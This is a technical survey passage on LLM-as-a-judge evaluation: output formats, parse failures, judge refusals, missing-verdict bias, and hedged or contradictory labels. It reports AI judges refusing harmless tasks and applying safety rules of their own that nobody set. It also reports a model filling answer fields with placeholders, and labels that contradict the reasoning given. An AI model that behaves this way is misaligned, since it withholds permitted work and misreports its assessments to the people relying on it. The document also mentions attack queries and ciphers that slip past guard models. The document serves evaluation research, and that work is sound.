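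A filled field is much weaker evidence of a considered verdict, because a model that is forced to fill it will do so whether or not it has reached one. In the benchmark's main test, all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the worrying result for small models "wrong answer, valid schema". Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, another format with named fields. The model had skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It didn't have this problem with JSON, or when the software requested XML without enforcing it.

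The order of the fields also matters, because a model writes from left to right and its reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes first. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues had models join the last letters of several names and return a reason and an answer. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response put the answer before the reason, so the reason could only justify an answer already given.

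Most programs look up JSON fields by name, so they run the same way even if the judge writes its verdict before its reasoning. A developer needs to read some raw outputs to check the order. Putting "reasoning" above "verdict" in the prompt's example helps, and so does using software that enforces the schema's field order. The order matters less for a judge that writes hidden reasoning before its visible output.

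### Does the format change the judgment?

Tam and colleagues began a long dispute over whether required output formats make models less accurate. They tested five models and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched free text and sometimes beat it, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers. Neither result applies directly to judges, which pick from a few labels, as in classification, but may first have to reason about a long record of an agent's actions.

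Some of the losses were probably extraction errors. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87.0% of a set of school maths problems when the prompt simply asked for JSON, and 23.4% when it also specified the fields. In the study's table of errors, about 60% of Haiku's JSON answers to these problems failed to parse, which would account for most of the drop. Parse failures can't explain all the losses, because Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the letter puzzle with JSON when only 0.15% of its answers failed to parse.

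In November 2024, Kurt blamed the prompts in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, which sells structured generation software and so had an interest in the outcome, but the post links to code for repeating the tests. One of the original JSON prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming a tool. With better, matching prompts, Llama 3 8B scored one to four points higher with enforced structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks.

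Kurt also rescored one set of free-text answers without running the model again. A strict pattern marked 35% of them correct. Claude 3 Haiku, which Tam and colleagues had used to read the answers, marked 57% correct, and a more flexible set of patterns marked 61%. Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after looking at the answers the strict one had missed, so they might do worse on new data. Even so, changing the extraction rule moved the score by 26 points, far more than enforcing the structure did. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepted that the original study had serious flaws but still concluded that structure could hurt performance.

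Later researchers measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across their six open-weight models, Lee and colleagues found that the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a statistically significant change, 36 showed one before enforcement. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy from the request. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues reached a compatible result with eleven open models. When the prompt and expected format stayed the same, enforcement left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

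*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Together with the collapse of GPT-5.4 nano on XML, this suggests that enforcement usually does little harm but occasionally causes a severe loss for some combinations of model and format, which an average over many models would hide. Anyone choosing a judge should run it with and without enforcement on the same human-labelled items, particularly since these experiments tested maths, science and puzzles, not safety judgments.

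Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and impose the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary prose and then converted the answer in a second call. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. The converting model can also make mistakes, as Llama 3 8B sometimes did in tests by Tam and colleagues. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines reasoning and formatting in one pass by applying the format constraint once the model produces a chosen trigger token.

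This order also helps when a safety judge refuses in its free text. The software may still force it to produce a label, but the refusal stays in the raw output, where a program or a person can find it.

### A judge with nearly perfect formatting

A capable judge may follow an output format without enforcement. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models on 48,662 questions. GPT-5.4 then graded all 486,620 answers, one per call. The prompt specified JSON with three fields: the answer found in the response, a verdict of CORRECT or INCORRECT, and a short justification. The output followed this format in 100% of the 414,520 multiple-choice calls (to two decimal places) and 99.99% of the 72,100 others.

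With formatting errors ruled out, Berriche and colleagues checked the judge for other mistakes. In 1,733 calls the judge wrote NONE in the first field to indicate that the tested model never settled on an answer. In another 50,456 its verdict differed from that of a pattern-matching rule. They drew 60 cases from each group, and two people labelled them independently. The judge was right in 113 of the 120. In some of the seven errors it credited an answer that the model had mentioned but not committed to, and in others it missed a real answer in messy output.

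Two of the seven came from the grading instructions, which mishandled the difference between true-or-false and letter answers on one task. The judge returned well-formed JSON with the wrong verdict, so a format check could not have caught the error. Berriche and colleagues found the mismatch and corrected it before calculating scores. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped locate the problem because it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts overall, but clearly less often on that task.

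The 120 cases were deliberately hard, so 94% is not the judge's overall accuracy. It made no mistakes on a random sample of 80 decisions. The audit also measured whether answers were correct, a task that gives a judge little reason to refuse. Harmful material might produce more refusals, so near-perfect formatting on cybersecurity quizzes is weak evidence of how a judge would handle such material.

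### Reading the probabilities directly

A program can skip the written verdict and compare the probabilities of the label tokens where the verdict would appear. If UNSAFE is more likely than SAFE, the program records UNSAFE. The result is repeatable and takes a single pass through the model. The program can also keep the probabilities, for instance to average over a range of scores. This method requires access to the token probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model has that access, but users of a commercial service may not.

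Comparing token probabilities may not give the same result as reading a written answer. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues scored the tested models both ways. Gemma 4 got 45.7% when the program searched its written answers for a pattern and 86.6% when it compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 got 85.9% with the pattern search and 59.2% with the probabilities. The models were taking a test rather than judging, but a threshold or error rate measured with one method still may not hold for the other. A judge that needs to reason should do so before the program reads its probabilities.

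Guard models suit this method because they answer in a fixed format, but the program must read the probabilities at the exact position of the label. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study how two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, handle disguised harmful requests. One guard puts two line breaks before its label, and the other puts a short phrase. The researchers first read one guard's probabilities at the wrong position and got a block rate of zero, although that guard blocks almost everything.

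At that position the guard was about to output something other than a label, so both labels had almost no probability. The comparison still picked the more probable one, which was always "safe". Spaces can cause a similar error, because the same label is often a different token when it has a space before it.

A block rate of zero can be accurate. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the requests with real ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100, even after they corrected the position at which they read the verdict. To tell an accurate zero from a misreading, they add up the probabilities of the two labels at that position and report the average for each run. A total near 1 means the guard was about to give one of the labels. They treat a clearly lower total as a format failure, not as a finding about the guard.

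The total is Z in the poison example, where its value of 0.10 would reveal the refusal that constrained decoding hid. An average can hide a few such cases. If 95 items have a total of 1 and five have a total of 0.10, the average is still 0.955. It is safer to save the total for every item and count any item whose total is below a chosen limit as a missing verdict.

A high total shows only that the program has read the guard's verdict correctly. On ordinary, undisguised harmless requests, WildGuard blocked 45 out of 100 and Llama Guard blocked 23. The program extracted these verdicts without error, but the guards had misjudged the requests.

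## Outputs with no verdict

Even a good extraction rule sometimes finds no verdict. Many programs log all these cases as "parse errors", although the judge may have reached its output limit, lost its connection or refused to assess the text. The cause affects whether retrying will help and whether the remaining verdicts still represent the whole set.

### Seven causes

Companies that host models usually send each output with a *stop reason*, a short code for why the model stopped writing. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude models return "end_turn" after a normal finish, "max_tokens" at the length limit and "refusal" when they decline. The table uses Anthropic's codes, but other companies have similar ones.

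| Cause | What the log contains | Is the same request likely to work next time? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax, such as a missing bracket | Normal finish, some text, a JSON error | Sometimes, but enforcing a schema works better |
| Truncation before the label | "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | Rarely, without a higher limit or a shorter input |
| Endless repetition | Usually "max_tokens", with the same words over and over | Rarely, without a new prompt or judge |
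| Empty fields | Normal finish, valid JSON, blank verdict | Rarely, if the prompt is the cause |
| Score in words or out of range, such as "high" or 11 | Normal finish, readable text | Sometimes, but clearer instructions work better |
| Failed request | An error code and nothing from the judge | Usually, if the service was busy or down |
| Judge refusal | "refusal", or an ordinary reply that declines | Rarely, though a different judge may answer |

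A plain retry works best when the failure happened by chance. If a busy server rejected the request, a second attempt a minute later will probably succeed, but a request with an invalid setting will fail every time. Retries help less when the judge's output is faulty, because many evaluations always take the most likely token, so the same request tends to produce the same fault.

Some judgments still have no verdict after several attempts. For *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that assess how AI agents use tools, researchers twice reran every judgment that had no verdict, and about 3.3% of all judgments still had none. One cause was that some outputs from GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B nearly filled certain judges' context windows, and those judges kept stopping early or writing broken JSON. A third rerun would probably have failed too, but a shorter input or a judge with a larger context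 window might have worked.

The raw output alone may not show why a verdict is missing. A blank output can be a refusal, but Claude sometimes also returns nothing after a normal finish, typically in conversations that use tools. The stop reason distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't distinguish repetition from ordinary truncation, so someone has to look at the end of the text. A useful log therefore keeps the stop reason, any error code and the raw output together.

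### Failure rates

Judges seldom fail to give a valid score when they only have to write a number. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, asked seven judges to score answers with a single whole number from 1 to 10. The share of outputs in which their program found no valid score ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4.1 to 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. For every judge, more than half of the failures were either scores in words, such as "Score: high", or outputs that stopped before the score. The rest were numbers outside the scale and ranges such as "7–8".

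Of GPT-4.1's failures, 42% gave words instead of a score and 11% stopped early. Of Qwen3-14B's, 22% gave words and 47% stopped early. These shares are approximate. Qwen's figures imply that about 0.85% of its outputs stopped before the score, but only 0.4% reached the length limit.

That limit was 16 tokens, which is enough for "Score: 8" but not for a judge that starts with an introductory sentence. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave every judge 1,024 tokens to avoid this problem. A judge that writes one letter and stops uses no more tokens under the higher limit. Five of the judges in the paper sometimes wrote UNCLEAR instead of rating a text from 1 to 5, which gives a program no verdict but is still informative to a human reader.

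Some judges fail much more often when they write longer outputs in languages other than English. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight judges assess code comments that models had written in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Each judge had to return JSON with a list of errors and an overall label. The researchers translated the whole prompt, including the field names, and compared four prompting styles.

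Most judges rarely produced unreadable output, but gpt-oss-20b did so for more than 20% of prompts. LongCat Flash Chat failed unusually often in every language when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B almost always produced readable output in most settings, but not when it had to reason in Greek. Katzy and colleagues trace the failures to malformed JSON, endless repetition and refusals. They report one combined rate for all three, so a reader can't tell which judges needed a higher output limit and which were refusing.

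When prompted to reason in Polish or Dutch, Qwen3-VL-235B returned correctly structured JSON with empty fields in more than 60% of the Polish cases and more than 80% of the Dutch ones. These blanks are especially easy to misread in this task because an empty list of errors can also mean that the judge found none. A program can catch them by requiring a value for the overall label.

Step-by-step reasoning also produced the best agreement with human experts, though by a small margin, so abandoning it everywhere would be a mistake. It is safer to test each combination of judge, language and prompt on a small sample before a full run.

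Splitting a judgment into several requests gives it more chances to fail. One of the four prompting styles used seven requests per item. If each request failed independently 3% of the time, about 19% of items would lack at least one part, since 1 − 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.19.

Very small judges can cause most of the failures in a study. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, the smallest of seven judges, with about a billion parameters, gave unreadable output in 23% of its ratings and accounted for more than half of all failures. Above that size, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of failure. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older commercial model, which left out closing brackets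 and put stray spaces in field names and verdicts.

### Judges that refuse

A judge refusal can take two forms. The hosting company's safety filter may stop the request, and the program then receives a refusal code and usually no text. Or the judge may write something like "I can't assess this", which comes with the code for a normal finish. An extraction rule can't distinguish this written refusal from a formatting mistake.

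Bellibatlu and colleagues classified every output as a verdict, a refusal flagged by the provider, or malformed text. Providers flag refusals with different codes. Anthropic uses "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that recognised only one company's code would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others.

Their study covered 25 judges and four tasks. In one task, the judge chose which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 1,000 of these requests, with the following results:

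| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 583 |
| Refusal flagged by the provider | 249 |
| Malformed text | 168 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other 22 judges refused none. If the researchers had combined refusals with malformed text, Sonnet would have appeared to break the format 41.7% of the time. Sonnet produced malformed output for 168 of the 751 requests it answered, a rate of 22.4%, which is still poor. A clearer format instruction could have helped only with those 168. Some of them may also have been written refusals, since the study counted only flagged responses as refusals.

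The task was harmless. Sonnet had to choose between two passages from medical research. It refused nothing in the other three tasks, which covered factual statements, summaries and chatbot answers. The subject of the text apparently triggered the refusals, so a judge that has worked well on one subject may need testing again on another.

Safety evaluations contain much more sensitive text than this, but judges don't necessarily refuse to assess it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a usable verdict for all 72,620 judged outputs, without an enforced schema. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, however, found that many models' built-in caution made them less suitable for judging responses, particularly in languages with little training data.

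The instructions in a judge prompt can also cause refusals, whatever text is being judged. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that several recent Claude models may decline if the prompt asks them to put their reasoning in a JSON field, and judge prompts often include such a field before the verdict. Instead of retrying the same prompt on another model, Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or the evidence, or reading the summary of the model's thinking that the service can provide separately. Because benchmark items usually share the same instructions, these refusals could affect every item.

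For most other refusals, another Claude model can usually answer the same request, and Anthropic's service can switch models automatically. This restores coverage, but the benchmark then has two judges, and the second handles mainly the sensitive items and may be less capable. If the two judges draw the line between SAFE and UNSAFE in different places, part of the safety score will depend on which items the first judge refused. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so researchers can report how many verdicts came from each judge. They can also have the second judge assess some items that the first one answered, to see how often the two agree.

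A refusal can also cut off an output partway through. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial output. A program that searches for a label before it checks the stop reason could find SAFE in the partial output and record a verdict even though the judge never finished.

### Two safety questions without a score

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto evaluated a small Brazilian language model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026). They compared six models on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, with Claude scoring each answer from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score any model's answers to two of the six safety questions, whatever the answers contained.

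The program averaged the four remaining scores and printed the result as usual. Nothing in the report showed that a third of the safety category was missing. Menezes and colleagues searched the project's older reports for the same refusal code and found it in all eight that had used this test.

The missing scores could have changed the result a lot. The final Manacá model averaged 9.00 on the four questions, and two scores of 1 would have lowered that to 6.33. Another model averaged 9.75, but a gap of 0.75 on four questions is very weak evidence of which model is safer. The project's main safety claim does not depend on these scores because it comes from a separate test with 218 items.

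Every model lost the same two questions, so the comparison between models was still fair. But the category was now narrower and had probably lost its most sensitive questions. Menezes and colleagues changed their reporting code to print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals for each model. Either change would have exposed the problem in the first report.

### Missing at random

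Whether researchers can safely ignore missing verdicts depends on why they are missing. Verdicts are *missing at random* if, among items with the same recorded features, such as topic and length, the missing verdicts would have been much like the ones that arrived. Verdicts lost to network faults usually meet this condition, because dropped connections are unrelated to whether the judged text is harmful.

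Refusals usually don't meet it. The details that make a response harmful can also make a judge refuse to discuss it, so the lost verdicts would have been UNSAFE more often than the others. Let c be the coverage, a the share of UNSAFE verdicts among the items that have one, and m the share that the missing items would have had. Then

share of UNSAFE over all items = c × a + (1 − c) × m

Suppose a judge assesses 75 of 100 responses and marks 15 of them UNSAFE, so c = 0.75 and a = 0.20. If the verdicts are missing at random, m is also about 0.20, and 20% is a fair estimate for the whole set. If the judge refused to assess the other 25 because they were harmful, m is 1 and the unsafe share of the whole set is 40%. The 75 verdicts are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is right and can at best limit the range of possible values.

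Even with high coverage, the measured attack success rate can be badly wrong when harmful responses are rare. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed and the judge refuses to rate exactly those five, coverage is 95% but the measured rate is zero.

Losing more verdicts can do less damage if the losses follow no pattern. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how often judges change their verdicts, the program could read only about 76% of one judge's outputs. The researchers did not find the failures concentrated in any group of prompts, so the remaining verdicts were probably a reasonable sample. Enforcing a schema later raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8% for every judge and benchmark.

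Xu and colleagues left failed outputs out of their comparison of original answers with altered versions. They had checked that the mix of failures was nearly the same for both, within one percentage point for each type. Because there were also few failures, leaving them out is unlikely to have created the differences they found.

Truncation can also break the condition. If a judge writes more about difficult cases, a tight length limit will remove mostly difficult cases. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the longest outputs from two of the tested models were especially likely to lack a verdict, so excluding outputs without a verdict affects those two models more than the rest.

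The refusals in the Portuguese evaluation are a different problem because they depended only on the question. Researchers can sometimes correct for a known pattern in missing verdicts by giving more weight to similar items that have verdicts. But no answer to either question had a score, and the remaining data contained no items similar enough to use instead.

### Rewording and refusals

A small change to the judge's instructions can affect whether it answers. For example, the question might change from "Is this response harmful?" to "Does this response give usable instructions for causing harm?" If the judge refuses more often with the second wording, the two sets of verdicts don't cover the same items.

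In the earlier example, suppose a new wording gets the judge to assess all 100 responses, including the 25 it had refused:

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Responses assessed | 75 | 100 |
| Marked UNSAFE | 15 | 40 |
| Share marked UNSAFE | 20% | 40% |

The measured share doubles, although the judge's verdict is the same on every response it assessed both times. The new wording only made the judge give a verdict more often, but a reader might think it made the judge stricter.

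Comparing only the 75 responses with two verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out the 25 where the wording determined whether there was a verdict. Among the 75, both wordings give 20% and the verdicts agree perfectly, so the wording seems to have no effect. A drug trial would have a similar flaw if side effects drove the sickest patients to quit and it counted only those who completed the treatment.

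*JudgeSense* contains a real version of this comparison, because it gave the judges each item in two wordings. For Sonnet's relevance task, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not determine whether the verdicts agreed for 130 of the 500 pairs. If these are the pairs with at least one refusal, Sonnet's 249 refusals mean that it refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one in 11. In that case, the topic affected whether Sonnet refused much more than the wording did. Even so, because of the missing verdicts, Sonnet's rate of agreement between the two wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%.

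The researchers also repeated their comparison of the three Claude judges using only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimated effect of rewording changed by less than 0.01 for each judge, so the differences between the judges were not caused by their answering different items. This check cannot show what Sonnet would have decided about the items it refused.

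Rewording had a larger effect on malformed text. Sonnet's output was unreadable 32.7% of the time under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, perhaps because some of the prompts did not tell the judge to reply with a single letter. Much of the apparent disagreement between wordings therefore came from differences in how often the program could read the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not treat this result as evidence that rewording had changed Sonnet's judgment.

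Alongside the overall refusal rate, they track how often exactly one of two wordings leads to a refusal. For Sonnet, that figure would be about 2%, based on the inferred 11 pairs, compared with an overall refusal rate of about 25%. A developer choosing between two judge prompts can calculate both numbers from the stop reasons, without human labels.

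## Hedged and contradictory verdicts

A judge can complete its assessment, without refusing or running out of space, and still reach a conclusion that fits neither label, such as "mostly fine, apart from the last paragraph". If the program has only two labels, or constrained decoding allows only two, the verdict is still recorded as SAFE or UNSAFE, and nobody can later tell it from a clear one.

### Four cases

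A two-label rule can hide four different situations. The examples in the table are invented.

| Case | What the judge might write | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is uncertain | "Probably harmless, but I can't tell whether these doses are real." | More information or a more capable judge |
| The text is partly harmful | "Most of this is sound advice, but the last step shows how to disable the alarm." | A rule for mixed content |
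| The policy does not settle the question | "This is an accurate translation of a hateful slogan. The policy doesn't mention translation." | A clearer policy |
| The reasoning contradicts the label | "These instructions are complete and would work. Verdict: SAFE" | Finding out which part is wrong |

More information helps only if the judge lacks it. A judge may be sure about every sentence in a partly harmful text and still have no label for the whole. If the policy doesn't cover such text, two experts who agree on all the facts can still choose different labels. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes a similar distinction. It calls a task ambiguous if the instruction lacks the context needed to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. Adding context can resolve the ambiguity, but a vague concept needs a better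 definition.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which the correct verdict depends on the policy. A user asked for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and said that talk of its dangers only creates panic. The tested model translated it accurately. The guard model YuFeng-XGuard labelled the response safe, while another guard, MD-Judge, labelled it unsafe. The benchmark's policy counts a faithful translation of harmful content as unsafe unless the response puts it in a safe context, such as criticism, so YuFeng-XGuard was wrong. But the researchers ran each guard with its own recommended template, so YuFeng-XGuard was probably never given that rule, and without it either label would be defensible.

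A judge may also fill a gap in the policy without expressing doubt. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether a chatbot's responses were safe, including its responses to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the responses to these requests unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice. Its labels were easy to extract, but only its explanations showed that it was applying a rule of its own.

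### When the reasoning contradicts the label

Suppose a judge writes, "The response lists the parts, the tools and the order of assembly, and a reader could build the device from it. Verdict: SAFE". A rule that extracts the verdict line returns SAFE. The label may be a mistake, or it may refer to the user's request instead of the response. The explanation may also omit a reason for the label, for example that the device is a legal toy, in which case there is no contradiction.

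Wrong labels are probably more common when "true" can mean something bad. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether a response meets a criterion, and some criteria describe faults, such as "fails to give the user accurate information". An accurate response does not meet this criterion, so the correct verdict is "false", which they explain over several paragraphs of the prompt. A judge that misunderstood could praise the response and then write "true".

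When a judge's label contradicts its reasoning, there is a good case for keeping the label. It is the judge's answer to the question the developer asked, and a program can extract it the same way every time. Using the reasoning instead requires a person or a second model to interpret it, and a second model can make mistakes too. But the reasoning makes specific claims that a person can check, whereas the label is a single word that could easily be the wrong one. A cautious developer might record neither and treat the item as undecided. That avoids acting on a faulty judgment, but it lowers coverage and probably removes difficult items more often than easy ones.

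*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, suggests that when a judge's verdict is wrong, its explanation seldom supports the right one. The researchers used a model to infer which verdict each explanation implied. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the explanation implied the judge's own verdict 65.8% of the time and the human label only 17% to 18% of the time, with each class weighted equally. A check for contradictions between verdict and explanation would therefore miss most wrong verdicts.

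Detailed reasoning can also be false. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models decided whether programs met their written requirements. They rejected a correct program and gave an explanation 4,190 times, and in 48% of these cases the main complaint was a logic error that did not exist. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts also raised its rate of wrong rejections on one test from 26.2% to 58.5%, and lowered its rate of wrong acceptances from 2.4% to zero.

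Whether a judge gives its verdict before or after its explanation affects how well the two match. Zhang, Li and colleagues had a separate model check whether each explanation supported its verdict, using questions from medicine and science. The match was better when the verdict came first in seven of eight settings. Putting the verdict first also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models, so the better match may not be just the result of the judge justifying a decision it had already made. The researchers suggest that writing an inaccurate explanation first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Both judges they tested were fairly small, so the usual advice to let a judge reason first may not suit small judges.

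On this evidence, a contradiction between label and reasoning is more useful as a warning than as a reason to reverse the label. A program can keep the label and mark the item for review. Counting the two kinds of contradiction separately, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* does, also helps. In a safety filter, a SAFE label with reasoning that describes harm is more dangerous than an UNSAFE label with reasoning that describes none. If nearly all the contradictions are of one kind, the judge has probably misunderstood the question.

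### From a graded assessment to a label

Developers who want more detail can ask for a score or add a middle category, but a filter still has to allow or block the text. There are several ways to get from one to the other:

- The program counts a middle category, such as "disputed", as either SAFE or UNSAFE.
- The program compares a score with a threshold. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, it might record UNSAFE for 3 or above.
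- The program reads the probability of every score and compares either the most likely score or the probability-weighted average with the threshold.
- The judge lists every label that a reasonable reader of the policy could defend, and the user of the results decides what to do with items that have both.

If p(k) is the probability of score k, the weighted average is

average = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

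Suppose a judge gives a response a score of 1 with probability 0.40, 4 with probability 0.25 and 5 with probability 0.35, and the threshold for UNSAFE is 3. A program that uses the most likely score, 1, records SAFE, while one that uses the average, 0.40 + 1.00 + 1.75 = 3.15, records UNSAFE. Someone who saved only the judge's written answer would see a 1, the lowest possible score, even though the judge put 60% of the probability on the two highest scores.

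The average can mislead too. If the judge gives a 1 with probability 0.80 and a 5, the worst score, with probability 0.20, the average is 1.8 and the response passes. A developer worried about rare but severe harm could instead set a maximum probability for high scores. The average is also 3 both for a judge that is sure of moderate harm and always gives a 3, and for one that is split evenly between 1 and 5. Partly harmful text might produce the steady 3, while the split might come from an uncertain judge, so it is worth saving all the probabilities.

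In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the average of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score on tests where the judge has to identify the better of two responses. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because the two responses often had the same most likely score. When GPT-4o gave scores from 1 to 9 without explaining them, this happened on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a collection of such tests. The average identified the better response in 72% of those tied pairs.

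The gains were smaller on RewardBench's safety questions. When the judges gave scores without explanations, using the average score instead of the most likely one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 78.2% to 80.8%. When Llama explained its scores first, the average was less accurate than the most likely score, at 73.0% against 76.2%. These tests are evidence that the average usually ranks responses better, but none of them used a threshold, and a method that ranks well can still put many responses on the wrong side of one.

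Explanations also made the judges' scores less spread out. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Wang and colleagues think this is because the judge writes out one line of reasoning, which then largely determines the score. A developer who reads the probabilities after the reasoning may therefore overestimate the judge's certainty. Running the judge several times might recover some of the spread, since the reasoning could differ each time, but the study did not test this.

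Asking for a score can also change the judgment itself. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that judged identical content differently when only the requested output format changed. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a related inconsistency, where a judge scores one response above another but does not prefer it when comparing the two directly. Switching from labels to scores therefore needs the same check against human labels as any other format change.

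### A middle class counted both ways

C-SafeQA, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, shows how much the treatment of a middle category can matter. It contains four models' responses to 9,415 risky Chinese queries, 8,877 of which use an attack method to get past the models' safeguards. The reference labels are safe, unsafe and disputed. Strong language models assigned most of the labels, and three experts checked samples, with more checks where the models disagreed.

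The researchers used these labels to test seven automatic judges. One of them, Qwen3Guard, has a middle class of its own, which the researchers also treat as "disputed". They calculated its results on the attack queries twice:

| "Disputed" counts as | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% |
| UNSAFE | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% |

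Qwen3Guard ranks first in accuracy among the seven judges if "disputed" counts as SAFE, but sixth if it counts as UNSAFE. Switching from SAFE to UNSAFE moves it up from third to second on F1, which combines the share of unsafe responses caught with the share of flags that are correct.

The published figures imply that the middle class held about 3,300 responses, roughly 31% of them unsafe according to the reference labels. The share was about 11% among responses Qwen3Guard labeled safe and 63% among those it labeled unsafe. Counting the middle class as either safe or unsafe therefore discards information. Counting it as unsafe catches about 1,040 more unsafe responses but wrongly flags about 2,270 more safe ones. Whether about two false alarms per extra catch is acceptable depends on what the filter protects.

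Yang and colleagues excluded the 465 responses with a disputed reference label from these calculations, which is reasonable because there is no agreed answer to compare a judge's verdict with. But 365 of them came from two of the 21 attack methods, both of which use encoded text. The results therefore provide less evidence about how judges handle the unclear cases that those methods produce.

The researchers separated disputed outputs from missing verdicts, which are outputs they could not convert to any label. Among 35,508 responses to attack queries, the guard model NemoGuard produced 625 missing verdicts and WildGuard 119, while MD-Judge gave nine unknown labels. The researchers excluded these outputs from the accuracy figures and published the number of valid outputs for each judge, so readers can see that NemoGuard's results cover slightly fewer responses than the others.

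### More than one acceptable label

Sometimes the problem is the assumption that each item has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could reasonably accept more than one label. Most studies use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one label even in these cases. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater selects every label that could reasonably apply.

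Suppose three raters agree that, of 100 responses, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly not toxic and 30 could reasonably be labelled either way. Under forced choice, a rater who labels all 30 doubtful responses toxic reports a rate of 50%, one who labels them all not toxic reports 20%, and one who tosses a coin for each reports about 35%. The first two raters give different labels to 30 responses even though they hold the same view of each one. With response sets, where raters give every label they consider reasonable, all three would give the same answers.

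Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several labels are reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same results.

Language models resolve such cases differently. The researchers estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For rating the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. A judge can therefore match people's forced choices well because it breaks ties as they do, yet still disagree with them about which labels are acceptable.

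Forced-choice ratings can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, reports that judges chosen by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. This worst-case figure depends partly on simulation. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions, based on the judges' behaviour, about how often people would have accepted another label. The problem exists without the simulation, but its size in practice is uncertain.

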